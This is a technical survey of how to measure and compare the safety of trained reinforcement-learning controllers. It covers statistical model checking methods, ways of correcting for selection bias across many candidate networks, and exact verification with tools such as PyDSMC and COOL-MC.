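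Measuring a small probability accurately is harder still. Suppose the engineer wants the estimate to be within 5% of the true value, so that a probability of 1% comes out between 0.95% and 1.05%. With the normal approximation, the number of runs is

k ≈ (1.96 / 0.05)² × (1 − p) / p

This gives about 152,000 runs for p = 1% and 15.4 million for p = 0.01%. Almost all of those runs end safely, and each safe run adds very little information.

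Parmentier (2025), in *Improvements in Statistical Model Checking*, names two methods that reduce the number of runs needed, importance sampling and importance splitting. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. On the small grid from the first example, the west policy collides when the steering fails at two turns in a row, which happens with probability 0.01. Suppose the engineer raises the failure probability at those two turns from 0.1 to 0.5. A quarter of the runs now end in a collision. Each of the two failures is five times more likely than before, so the program counts each collision as (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04 instead of 1. The average is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, the correct probability, and the same accuracy takes 33 times fewer runs.

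To use importance sampling, the engineer has to know the simulator's probabilities, be able to change them, and know roughly how failures happen. If the policy has a second way of colliding that the changed simulator makes less likely, that kind of collision may never occur in the runs. The estimate will then be too low and its interval misleadingly narrow. The Clopper–Pearson interval also no longer applies, because the results are no longer just 0s and 1s.

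Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities, but the program saves the state whenever a run gets closer to failure and starts many new runs from that state. On the grid, it would first estimate how often the vehicle misses the first turn (0.1), then restart from just after the missed turn to estimate how often it misses the second (also 0.1), and multiply the two. The simulator must be able to save and restore its state, and the engineer needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. Splitting helps little if a single random event can take the vehicle from safety to a crash, because there is no intermediate state to restart from.

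### Choosing a tool

The main choice is between tools that need a formal model of the task and tools that work with an ordinary simulator. The modes program, part of the Modest Toolset of model checkers, needs a model in a formal language such as JANI. MoGym builds on modes and lets the engineer train a policy on the same model. Writing the model takes work, but a small enough model also allows probabilistic model checking.

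Most reinforcement learning tasks exist only as simulator code. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a Python tool for these cases. It works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, a standard interface with basic functions for starting an episode and taking a step. Since the basic interface can neither save a state nor change the simulator's probabilities, estimating how often rare failures occur would need extra programming. Version 0.3.9 of the tool came out in July 2026.

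The engineer writes a short function that returns 1 if a run ended in a collision and 0 otherwise, and PyDSMC then chooses a statistical method. The choice depends on whether the engineer fixes the number of runs or the width of the interval, and on whether the property is a probability, a value with known limits or a value without known limits:

| Setting | Probability | Value with limits | Value without limits |
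|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runs, standard | Normal | Student's t | Student's t |
| Fixed runs, sound | Clopper–Pearson | DKW | None |
| Fixed width, standard | Chow–Robbins | Sequential Student's t | Sequential Student's t |
| Fixed absolute width, sound | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding | None |
| Fixed relative width, sound | EBStop | EBStop | None |

DKW and EBStop are sound methods for average values such as the return. DKW bounds the whole distribution of results and uses those bounds to derive limits for the average. EBStop estimates how much the results vary to decide when to stop sampling. No method is sound when the results are unbounded, because a result too rare to appear in the sample could still be large enough to change the average. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a nominal 95% normal interval contained the true average only 39% of the time.

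The tool uses the standard methods by default, so an engineer who wants a guarantee has to select a sound method. The tool's package page includes an example that checks a crash property without enabling the sound option. The same page describes the setting kappa = 0.05 as the probability that the interval contains the true value, when it is the probability that the interval misses it.

In the PyDSMC paper, Gros and colleagues tested trained policies on eight benchmarks. These rows show how differently the methods behave:

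| Benchmark | Property | Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Reaches goal | Normal | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.49 | 2,000 |
| Minigrid | Collides | Normal | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 | 1,000 |
| Half Cheetah | Negative return | Normal | 0.009 | 0.0049 to 0.0131 | 1,000 |
| MountainCar | Return | EBStop | 95.12 | 92.78 to 97.53 | 31,000 |
| Breakout | Return | DKW | 25.81 | 24.84 to 37.54 | 10,000 (fixed) |

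In Minigrid, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. It reached the goal in only about half of its runs but apparently never hit an obstacle. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stood still until time ran out.

The collision estimate reached its target after 1,000 runs. A Clopper–Pearson interval for zero collisions in 1,000 runs would extend to 0.37%. The published interval is probably based on many more runs, because the tool measured all the properties together and one of them needed 249,000 runs.

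Sound methods can need many more runs, and this is clearest for returns. The MountainCar policy's return hardly varied, so a normal-approximation interval would have been narrow enough after a handful of runs. EBStop needed 31,000 because it has to allow for rare runs with very low returns, which could in principle fall to −999.

The Breakout interval is lopsided for the same reason. Under DKW with 10,000 runs, up to 1.36% of the probability could belong to results that never appeared in the sample. The highest possible score is 864, so the upper limit rises by 0.0136 × 864, or about 11.7 points. For the lower limit, DKW replaces the best 1.36% of the scores with zero, which lowers it by only about one point. For a collision probability, every result is 0 or 1, so making the interval sound widens it much less.

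### Why training curves are not enough

Researchers often skip this kind of measurement and judge a policy by its training curve, which shows the average return over recent training episodes. In the PyDSMC paper, Gros and colleagues tested how well this works by pausing training after every learning step and measuring the current policy in separate runs without exploration.

For one seed on Racetrack and one on a version of Minigrid, the training curve was mostly outside the 95% interval from the separate runs and peaked at a different time. The policy at the training curve's peak performed substantially worse than the best policy from the same training run.

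Even with ten seeds, the average training curve still differed clearly from the measured performance of both the average policy and the best one on Minigrid and on Half Cheetah, a simulated running task. On Racetrack and Minigrid, Gros and colleagues also plotted the range between the best and worst training runs, which was no better a guide.

The gap arises partly because the agent takes random actions during training, so its returns reflect mistakes that the finished policy would not make. The curve also averages over episodes played by many slightly different versions of the network, often with only a few episodes of each. Gros and colleagues found cases where the curve was accurate, but these were rare and they had to search for them. An engineer cannot recognise such a case without measuring the policy separately.

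Testing after every learning step takes too much computation for most projects, and Gros and colleagues recommend testing at regular intervals instead. The invented project does this with its ten checkpoint tests. The confidence interval from the final runs applies only to the chosen policy. A confidence interval for the architecture would also have to account for the variation between seeds, and with five seeds it would be wide however many runs the engineer simulated for each policy.

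## Comparing many candidates and picking one

A limited search found no published study that uses statistical model checking to choose an architecture for a reinforcement learning controller. Some studies compare network sizes but don't report how accurate their measurements are. Others use statistical model checking only after choosing the network by another method. An engineer therefore has to start from general methods for comparing policies and then allow for differences between random seeds.

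### The closest published comparisons

The closest example is a student report from Aalborg University, *Solving Euclidean Markov Decision Processes with Neural Networks* (Eilertsen, 2021). Eilertsen added DQN to UPPAAL Stratego, a tool that learns control strategies for formal models, and trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 units. The sweep also varied the learning rate, the replay buffer and several other settings, which gives 3,360 possible combinations. Eilertsen trained each configuration 25 times, for only 250 simulated runs each time, and ranked the configurations by median cost.

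The best network differed by task: one layer of 16 units for keeping a ball in the air with a piston, two layers of 128 for heating a house, and two layers of 2 for driving among other cars on a highway. The heating task gives the best evidence that size mattered, because its 14 best configurations all had two layers of 128. The three best networks also differed in learning rate, replay buffer and other settings, so Eilertsen's later comparisons between them cannot isolate the effect of size.

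*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) states that Stratego evaluates its finished strategies with statistical model checking. Eilertsen may also have used statistical model checking, but does not mention it and gives neither the number of evaluation runs nor any confidence intervals.

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* used statistical model checking to measure how well the trained networks played, but used KerasTuner, a general tuning library, to choose the number and size of the layers. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues tried several architectures for Racetrack but published results for only one.

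*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) compares two networks that estimate an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. A separate, conventional controller steers the aircraft, so neither network is a reinforcement learning policy. One network had a small bias on one side of the center line, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both still kept the aircraft on course well enough, because the controller tolerated the errors. Their tool, SYSAI, picks test cases near the edge of safe behavior to locate that edge effectively, so the share of failed tests is not a failure probability. SYSAI could in principle also train and compare architectures automatically, but He and Schumann left this out because it would take too long, with each simulated trip down the runway lasting about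 three minutes.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

The engineer in the invented project has 60 policies to compare. Suppose each policy collides in exactly 1% of runs and is tested on 200 runs. Each has a 13.4% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finishing its test without a collision, so about 8 of the 60 will look perfect. Even if they all collided in 2% of runs, twice the limit, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one would look perfect.

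This is selection bias. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the lowest of 60 estimates is usually too low. The same bias can affect comparisons between architectures. If all 60 policies have a true collision rate of 1%, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the 12 architectures has two or more policies, out of its five, that record no collisions in their test runs. An engineer could easily mistake this chance result for evidence of a better architecture.

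Eilertsen's report contains what looks like a real example. After the sweep, Eilertsen trained the three winning configurations another 25 times on the same tasks, and some of these new results used the same 250 training runs as the sweep. Lower costs are better, and Q-learning is the method that Stratego already used:

| Task | Winning network | Median cost in the sweep | Median cost when repeated | Q-learning |
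|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | One layer of 16 | Below 399 | 843 | 49 |
| Floor heating | Two layers of 128 | Lower than Q-learning | 425 | 402 |
| Highway, four cars | Two layers of 2 | Lower than Q-learning | 103 | 139 |

Two of the three winners did worse the second time. We would expect this after picking the best of thousands of configurations based on 25 noisy results each, though there could be another cause. The report does not discuss the drop.

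The highway winner was indeed the best configuration, but only at that amount of training. With 500 training runs, the configuration with one layer of 16 neurons reached a median cost of 31 on the same task, while the winner stayed at 103. More evaluation runs would not have revealed this, because the sweep stopped training too early.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

The simplest correction is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several intervals misses the true value is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities of missing. To keep the total at 5% for 60 policies, the engineer allows each interval a risk of 0.05/60, or about 0.083%. (In PyDSMC, this means setting kappa to 0.05/60.) By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of at most 0.01 then takes

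k = ln(2 × 60 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 38,917

runs for each policy, after rounding up, compared with 18,445 for one policy on its own. The number grows slowly, so 600 policies would need only about 50,400 runs each. Since the runs of different policies are independent, a slightly sharper formula also applies. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) give it in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. It lowers the number to 38,791, which is hardly worth the trouble.

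The same correction works with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are narrower when collisions are rare. For the policy with 50 collisions in 10,000 runs, the correction raises the upper end of the interval from 0.66% to 0.78%, and the policy still passes.

Running each of the 60 policies 38,917 times takes 2.3 million runs, fewer than the six million episodes used to train them. With a fast simulator, an engineer who had enough computing time for the training probably has enough for these runs too, and may not need a more elaborate method. But at three minutes per run, as in He and Schumann's simulator, they would take 13 years.

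Using fresh runs takes less computation. The engineer picks a winner from a small number of runs, discards those results, and then simulates perhaps 10,000 new runs of the winner alone. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for the new runs because they played no part in the choice. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues explain why new runs are needed with an analogy. If someone repeats a fair-coin experiment a million times and keeps only the result with the most heads, the coin will wrongly look biased in those tosses but not in new ones.

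If the winner fails its fresh test, the engineer will want to test the runner-up, which adds another chance of a false pass. It is better to decide beforehand how many finalists to allow and divide the 5% risk of a false pass among them. With three finalists, each needs at least 408 collision-free runs to pass, up from 299 with one finalist.

Fresh runs correct the estimate, but they do not improve the choice. Suppose 10 of the 60 policies collide in 0.2% of runs and the other 50 in 1%. After 200 runs each, about 7 policies from each group will have had no collisions, so a policy picked from among these has about an even chance of coming from the worse group.

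### Giving promising policies more runs

A policy with 30 collisions in its first 1,000 runs does not need another 37,917. Several methods save runs by dropping such policies early.

Successive elimination starts with the same number of runs for every policy and drops a policy once its interval lies entirely above another's. If the engineer plans at most five rounds, the procedure computes up to 300 intervals, and each may miss the true collision probability with probability 0.05/300. Suppose one policy has had no collisions after 1,000 runs, so its interval ends at 0.93%. The interval of a policy with 30 collisions begins at about 1.4%, so the engineer drops it. The interval of a policy with 20 collisions begins at about 0.7%, so that policy stays for the next round. The procedure stops when one policy is left or the five rounds are over. With at least 95% probability all the intervals are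 correct, and in that case the engineer never drops the best policy.

This method works well when a few policies are much better than the rest, but it can take many runs when two are nearly equal. Distinguishing a collision rate of 0.5% from one of 0.6% would take about 310,000 runs of each policy. A difference this small usually does not matter, so the engineer can instead drop only the policies whose intervals lie above the 1% limit, then choose among the others on speed or size.

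Another approach treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler with several machines has to divide a number of plays between trying each machine and using the one that has paid best so far. Here every policy is a machine. A common rule runs the policy with the lowest value of

estimated collision rate − c √(ln k / n)

where k is the total number of runs so far, n is the number for that policy, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose k is 10,000 and c is 0.1. A policy that collided in 2% of 400 runs scores 0.005, and one that collided in 3% of 100 runs scores slightly below zero. The second policy runs next, even though it looks worse, because its estimate is less certain.

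This rule limits the total number of collisions during the comparison, which is useful on a real vehicle, but collisions in a simulator do no harm. The rule also has no natural stopping point. A variant designed for choosing a single policy runs two at each step, the current leader and the rival whose interval has the lowest lower limit. It stops when the leader's upper limit is no more than a chosen tolerance above that rival's lower limit. If the intervals are correct, the leader is then within that tolerance of the best policy. Ordinary Clopper–Pearson intervals are not enough here, because the program checks after every step.

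Smart sampling comes from research on MDPs without a trained policy. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) describes the basic idea, which is to choose strategies at random and apply statistical model checking to the Markov chain each one induces. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues improved on this with a three-stage method. The first stage tests a batch of random strategies to estimate roughly how hard the problem is. The second draws a new, better-sized batch and keeps every strategy that succeeds at least once. The third repeatedly drops the worse half and divides the same total number of runs among the rest.

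Only the last stage is relevant to a fixed set of trained networks. With 20,000 runs per round, the 60 policies would get these numbers of runs:

| Policies left | 60 | 30 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs for each | 334 | 667 | 1,334 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The whole procedure takes at most about 140,000 runs, a sixteenth of the number required with the union bound. It stops early if the estimates for all remaining policies are accurate enough. Each round uses new runs, so chance results in earlier rounds don't bias the final estimate.

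The guarantee covers the accuracy of that estimate, but not whether the best policy survived. If one policy collides in 0.5% of runs and the other 59 in 1%, the program drops the best one in the first round about one time in seven, because 334 runs contain so few collisions. Larger early rounds would lower this risk. When failures are rare, successive elimination is probably the better choice for an engineer with runs to spare.

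D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues also use a sequential test when they only need to know whether a policy meets a limit. The engineer names a collision rate that is clearly good, say 0.5%, and one that is unacceptable, say 1%. After every run, the program updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far under the good rate to their probability under the unacceptable one. A safe run multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.99, which is slightly more than 1, and a collision multiplies it by 0.5. If the engineer allows a 5% risk of error in each direction, the policy passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19.

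A policy without any collisions passes after 585 runs, and each collision adds about 138 more. When 60 policies are tested together, the permitted risk of error for each falls to 0.085%, and a policy without collisions needs 1,403 runs to pass. The test is designed for results to be checked after every run, so it avoids the problem of adding runs until a policy passes. A policy whose true collision rate is between 0.5% and 1% may pass or fail.

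### Testing two finalists against each other

When only two policies are left, comparing them directly can be more efficient. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops a test for doing this with robots. The evaluator sets two limits in advance: the risk of declaring a difference that does not exist, and the maximum number of trials for each policy. After each pair of trials, the test continues, declares a difference, or stops without declaring one. It must stay within the risk limit, and it is designed to use few trials and rarely miss a real difference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) addresses comparisons where trials have more possible results than success and failure.

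A much simpler rule shows how a test like this can work. The engineer runs policies A and B in pairs and looks only at pairs in which exactly one of them collides. If the policies are equally safe, A and B are equally likely to be the one that collides. The program starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 4/3 when only B collides and by 2/3 when only A does, and declares A safer if the score reaches 20. If A is not safer, the program will wrongly declare it safer at most 5% of the time, however long the test runs. If A collides in 0.5% of runs and B in 1%, the engineer has to run roughly 3,500 pairs on average.

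If the engineer never declares a winner, the two policies may be equally safe or the test may have been too short. Either way, there is little reason to keep testing, since a difference that small is unlikely to affect the project. The method is impractical for all 60 candidates, which form 1,770 pairs.

### Trading safety against speed

Engineers rarely care only about collisions. On the first grid, the west policy was safer than the east policy but slower. The policies that no other policy beats on every measure form the Pareto front. An engineer who can see the whole front can decide how much speed to give up for a given gain in safety.

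D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues developed what they describe as the first method for estimating a Pareto front with statistical model checking. The method uses the same runs of a policy to compute one confidence interval for each objective. With two objectives, each policy's intervals form a rectangle. The worst corners of all the rectangles outline a front that the policies can achieve at the stated confidence, provided the union bound covers every policy and every objective. For 60 policies and two objectives, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 would take 42,382 runs per policy.

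To save runs, the algorithms first discard weak strategies and then test the survivors with fresh runs. The simplest rule discards a strategy if another has better averages on every objective. The most cautious rule also requires the two strategies' rectangles to be completely separate.

Researchers compared three algorithms on 40 versions of 15 models, including Racetrack maps with a penalty for leaving the track. The first algorithm repeatedly combines the objectives into a single weighted score. The second only discards strategies from its original set and gives the survivors more runs, while the third replaces each discarded strategy with a new one. The third gave the best Pareto front in 28 of the 37 cases with a clear winner. The algorithms usually did better with 3,333 initial strategies and few runs for each than with 100 and many runs.

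This result may not apply to neural networks. A strategy in these experiments is a number that a hash function turns into a fixed choice of action in each state, so generating a new one takes almost no computation, whereas a new policy in the invented project takes 100,000 training episodes. The algorithm that keeps its original set therefore suits neural networks better, even though it won only 5 of the 37 cases.

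The experiments also show that the result depends heavily on which candidates are compared. In one model, a person carrying more than one bottle at a time may drop one. Good strategies there are so rare that the estimated front was off by a factor of at least 10 in one version. On a Racetrack map, three different sets of random strategies gave clearly different fronts. No finite number of samples can rule out a better strategy that the program never drew, just as comparing 60 networks can't rule out a better one that the engineer never trained.

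The invented project has a fixed limit of 1%, so the engineer does not need the whole front. The engineer can drop every policy that fails the limit and take the fastest of the rest. The front becomes useful if the limit is negotiable.

### From policies to architectures

So far the comparison has produced a policy. To draw conclusions about its architecture, the engineer has to count each training run as one observation, no matter how many times the resulting policy runs in the simulator.

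If all five policies with two layers of 32 units pass the 1% limit, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of this architecture's training runs produce a passing policy. If a fraction q of runs pass, five passes in a row have probability q⁵, which is below 5% when q is less than 0.55. If the engineer picked this architecture out of the 12 because of this result, the union bound lowers the 55% to 33%.

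Showing that at least 90% of training runs pass requires 29 of 29 seeds to pass, or 45 of 46 if one may fail. Running 29 seeds for each of the 12 architectures would take 348 training runs instead of 60. Even then, a policy that passes its test is not necessarily safe.

Differences between architectures are just as hard to establish. If one architecture passes with all five seeds and another with three, the two could still be equally reliable, since chance alone would divide the eight passes this unevenly 44% of the time. With five seeds each, a single planned comparison needs a gap of at least four passes, such as five to one, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Twelve architectures form 66 pairs, so some large gaps will appear by luck.

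Simulating more runs per policy does little to make an architecture's average more precise. Suppose an architecture's policies collide in 0.8% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points between seeds. With five seeds and 10,000 runs each, the standard error of that average is 0.27 points, and even unlimited runs would not noticeably reduce it. Ten seeds with only 1,000 runs each would reduce it to 0.21 points, with a fifth as many runs in total but twice as many policies to train.

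If the project will install one trained network and never change its weights, the engineer should pick the best policy and confirm it with fresh runs, even if other seeds of the same architecture failed. If the team will train the controller again, for a new map or a modified vehicle, it matters how often the architecture produces a good policy.

The two aims can lead to different choices. On a harder version of the bouncing ball task, Eilertsen trained the winning configurations for 2,500 runs. With one layer of 16 units, a quarter of the trained controllers had a cost of 167 or less, but half had a cost of 818 or more. With two layers of 2 units, the lower quartile and the median were both 399, the cost of hitting the ball at every opportunity. The first configuration is better for someone who can train several networks and keep the best, while the second is safer for someone who can train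 only one.

How much an architecture's reliability matters depends on the resources each training run needs. If 40% of an architecture's training runs produce a passing policy, ten runs with different seeds give a 99% chance of at least one. A team that can train ten policies and test each one properly may do well with an unreliable architecture, as long as its best policies are good enough.

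## Computing the failure probability exactly with a formal model

The engineer in the invented project could have avoided sampling. The vehicle is always in one of 200 cells and is either at rest or moving in one of four directions, so the task has about 1,000 states. A program can query a network once in each state and calculate the network's collision probability from its outputs. Doing this for all 60 policies takes about 60,000 network calls, or one to four minutes at the speeds measured on Racetrack. Sampling with the union bound needed 2.3 million runs.

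Exact calculation has stricter requirements than sampling. The model must have a finite number of states and actions and specify the probability of every transition. The network's choice must depend only on the current state, and the part of the model that the policy can reach must fit in memory.

### Building and solving the chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues describe the procedure in *COOL-MC*, the 2022 paper that introduced the tool of the same name. (Dennis Gross is a different researcher from the Gros of the Racetrack experiments.) The engineer writes the model in PRISM, a language in which each rule gives a condition, an action and the probabilities of the possible next states. COOL-MC can also use this model as the training simulator, so the network learns the same task the tool later checks.

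The tool begins at the initial state and queries the network for an action. It adds only the states that this action can lead to, then does the same for each new state until none are left. Storm solves the resulting chain.

For example, suppose a robot has to get through a doorway:

| State | Command | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Forward | Enters the doorway (0.8) or stays outside (0.2) |
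| Outside | Detour | Enters a corridor with 500 further states |
| In the doorway | Slow | Gets through (0.90), slips back outside (0.08) or collides (0.02) |
| In the doorway | Fast | Gets through (0.97) or collides (0.03) |

One network commands "forward" outside and "slow" in the doorway. The tool queries it twice and builds a chain of four states: outside, in the doorway, through, and collided. It never adds the corridor, because the network never chooses the detour. If x is the probability of an eventual collision from outside and y the probability from the doorway, then

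x = 0.8y + 0.2x

y = 0.02 + 0.08x

The first equation gives x = y, and the second then gives x = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.17%. A network that commands "fast" in the doorway collides with probability 3%. Sampling would need several thousand runs of each network to tell the two apart reliably.

With a time limit, the probability of a collision within n steps is the average of the probabilities within n − 1 steps from the possible next states. From outside, the robot can't collide in one step. The probability is 1.6% within two steps, 1.92% within three and 2.09% within four, and it approaches 2.17% as the limit grows. For the invented project, the program would repeat the averaging 100 times.

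The calculation gives a collision probability for every state in the chain, including each of the 200 start cells, so the engineer can identify any dangerous start cells that the average doesn't reveal.

If a network chooses between "slow" and "fast" at random in the doorway, with equal probability, the probability of a collision there is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.025 and the probability of slipping back is 0.04. The overall collision probability is 0.025/0.96, or 2.6%.

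Keeping only the most probable action can badly distort the result. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a policy for the climbing game Crazy Climber had a collision probability of 0 with this simplification and 1 when the chain included every action the network could take. The property had no time limit, so even a tiny chance of a bad action at each step could make an eventual collision certain.

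### How large a model can be

Gross, Jansen and colleagues ran the original tool on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. These are some of their results, with the building time per state calculated from their figures:

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Building time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | 18 ms |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 s | 19 ms |
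| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 s | 21 ms |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 s | 13 ms |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 3 ms |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | 2 ms |

Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 collision model but solved the chain in under four minutes. At 12 × 12, the tool built the chain, but Storm failed to solve it.

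How much a policy shrinks the model depends on how much the policy influences changes in the state. In the collision task, an agent avoids two moving obstacles, and the chain contains every combination of their three positions on 100 cells (100³ = 1,000,000 states). The policy has little influence on where the obstacles go, so almost all the reduction was in transitions, which fell from 119 million to 29 million.

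The saving was much larger in a 2026 study, also titled *COOL-MC*, of a policy that orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank. The policy's orders largely determine the stock, and the chain had 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model.

The size of the chain also depends on the requirement, because the tool stops exploring a run once it knows whether the run meets the requirement. In the bridge maintenance study *COOL-MC*, the chain for "some bridge fails" had 27,856 states and took 51 seconds. The chain for "some bridge reaches poor condition" had 5,174 states and took 6.5 seconds, because a bridge becomes poor long before it fails.

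Randomised policies can remove most of the saving. In all four checks in the 2024 study of stochastic policies, the chain had as many states as the full MDP. For one collision avoidance policy, using only the most probable actions gave 625 states in 1.5 seconds, while including every possible action gave 15,625 states in 22 minutes. The probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84 either way. The finished controller will usually be easier to check if it can run without randomness.

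### Whether the size of the network matters

According to the 2024 study, the method can verify a network of any size. This is true in the sense that the tool needs only the network's output and never analyses its weights, but a larger network takes more arithmetic per query. The largest of the 12 architectures in the invented project, with three layers of 128 units, has 81 times as many weights as the one with two layers of 16.

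In the published experiments, the time per state seems to depend more on other factors than on the size of the network. All the networks in the table above have four layers and 512 neurons, except the smaller one for Frozen Lake, yet the time per state varied from 2 to 21 milliseconds. In the 2024 study, a collision avoidance network with two layers of 64 neurons took about 85 milliseconds per state, while a Crazy Climber network with two layers of 1,024 neurons took 32. This is probably because the collision model has far more transitions per state.

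In the bridge study, Gross fixed one of the network's inputs at a constant value to see how the policy would respond. The check took 30 to 42 minutes instead of about one. The network was the same size and the chain had about as many states as before, so the extra time must have come from how the tool handled the altered input.

None of these studies compares networks of different sizes on the same task, so they can't show how much size affects the total time. Size could also affect this time indirectly, because networks of different sizes may behave differently and reach different states. A small network that wanders around the map could take longer to check than a large one that drives straight to the goal. The engineer has to train the networks to find out which takes longer to check, and the answer may differ between seeds.

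### Ranking candidates against the best possible policy

Because the results are exact, the policy with the lowest computed collision probability among the 60 also has the lowest actual probability, so there is no selection bias to correct. The engineer could also check all ten checkpoints of every training run, which would take 600,000 network calls, or 10 to 40 minutes. But conclusions about an architecture would still depend on only five seeds.

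If the full MDP fits in memory, the engineer can also compare each network with the best possible policy and see when to stop searching. If the best possible probability of a safe arrival is 99.8% and a network with two layers of 16 units already reaches 99.7%, a larger network can improve on it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Comparing a trained policy with the best possible one is only fair if both have the same objectives. The trained platelet policy ran out of stock within 200 steps (100 days in this model) with probability 2.9%, while the best possible policy did so with probability of about 3 in 10 billion. However, the best possible policy only had to avoid running out, so it could order far too much and let the surplus expire, whereas the training reward penalised both shortages and waste. The gap therefore doesn't show that the network, with three layers of 256 units, was too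 small.

A more direct way to test whether a network is large enough is to compare its performance with that of the best possible policy. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a model of intensive care with 717 states, built from about 17,000 patient records. The probability of survival in the model ranged from 63.3% under the worst possible treatment policy to 87.51% under the best. Gross first trained a network to copy the best policy. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The final network, with four layers of 512 units, matched the best possible survival probability to four decimal places.

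This shows that the architecture can represent an optimal policy, but not that ordinary training would have found one. In the invented project, the engineer could test the network with two layers of 16 units the same way. If it copies the optimal policy but does badly after ordinary training, the problem is the training. If it fails to copy the policy, the network may be too small, although the copying could also have gone wrong.

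### Removing connections and inputs

Another way to look for a smaller design is to cut parts out of a trained network and check it again. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) set some of the weights to zero, rebuilt the chain and compared the exact probabilities before and after pruning. In the Taxi task, they could remove more connections without losing safety by starting with the smallest weights than by choosing at random.

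They also report that removing about 42% of the first layer slightly raised the probability that the taxi completed two jobs. But the original policy already completed both jobs with probability 1, so this can't be an improvement on the original.

If the engineer removes half the units from each layer of a network with two layers of 64 units and the collision probability stays below 1%, then a network with two layers of 32 can represent a good enough policy. Training that smaller network from scratch might still fail to find such a policy. If the pruned network fails the check, that is much weaker evidence about the architecture, because the remaining weights were not retrained after pruning.

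The same method can test how much an input matters. Cutting every connection from an input has the same effect as fixing that input at zero. When Gross and Spieker removed the agent's horizontal position in a collision avoidance task, the probability of avoiding a collision for 100 steps fell from 0.68 to 0.25. When they removed the passenger's horizontal position from the Taxi network, the probability of completing two jobs stayed at 1.

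In the platelet study, removing the input for the freshest stock raised the probability of running out from 2.9% to about 33%. Removing the input for the oldest stock lowered that probability slightly but raised the probability of a full inventory by 37%. Removing the input for the size of the pending order changed nothing, probably because the order has already arrived as fresh stock by the time the network makes its next decision.

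Sometimes an input can be made less precise instead of being removed. Gross replaced the ten-point condition rating of one bridge with three broad categories, and the failure probability hardly changed (3.547% before, 3.542% after). A redesigned network could perhaps use a cheaper, coarser inspection of that bridge.

These checks can also reveal a weakness in a policy with a perfect score. The sepsis network relied mostly on the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross warns that the network may just be continuing earlier doses, which works in the model but could fail where past treatment is a poor guide to the patient's condition. An engineer choosing between two equally safe networks might prefer the one that uses more of the relevant inputs.

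### Upper bounds for continuous states

If a vehicle's position can be any number, the tool can't query the network in each of the infinitely many states. An abstraction divides the state space into finitely many regions and treats each region as one state. The network may give different commands at different points in a region, so the abstraction allows all of them. The result is an MDP whose highest failure probability is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

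Suppose the doorway in the earlier example is one region, and the network commands "slow" in most of it but "fast" near the left edge. The abstraction allows either command anywhere in the region, so the bound is 3%. If the robot never goes near the left edge, its true collision probability is 2.17%. Splitting the region in two would separate the commands and could lower the bound, as long as the left part is also unreachable in the model.

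Coarser regions usually give looser bounds. Gross, Jansen and colleagues used the same idea on a taxi whose fuel gauge gave the same reading for several fuel levels. They allowed any action the network would take at any of those levels and calculated the best and worst outcomes. The gap between the two narrowed as the gauge became more precise.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) describes MOSAIC, an algorithm for continuous tasks. It analyses the network to find its possible actions in each region, then splits regions to tighten the upper bounds on the failure probability. After 50 rounds of splitting, the bounds were lower in many regions, and some new areas had a failure probability of zero. For a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, the bound was close to zero for large parts of the starting region, but only over seven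 time steps. Small overestimates can accumulate at every step, so the 100 steps in the invented project would be much harder.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz et al., 2021) takes a similar approach to aircraft collision avoidance. It uses neural network verification to find the possible commands in each region and model checking to bound the probability of a collision.

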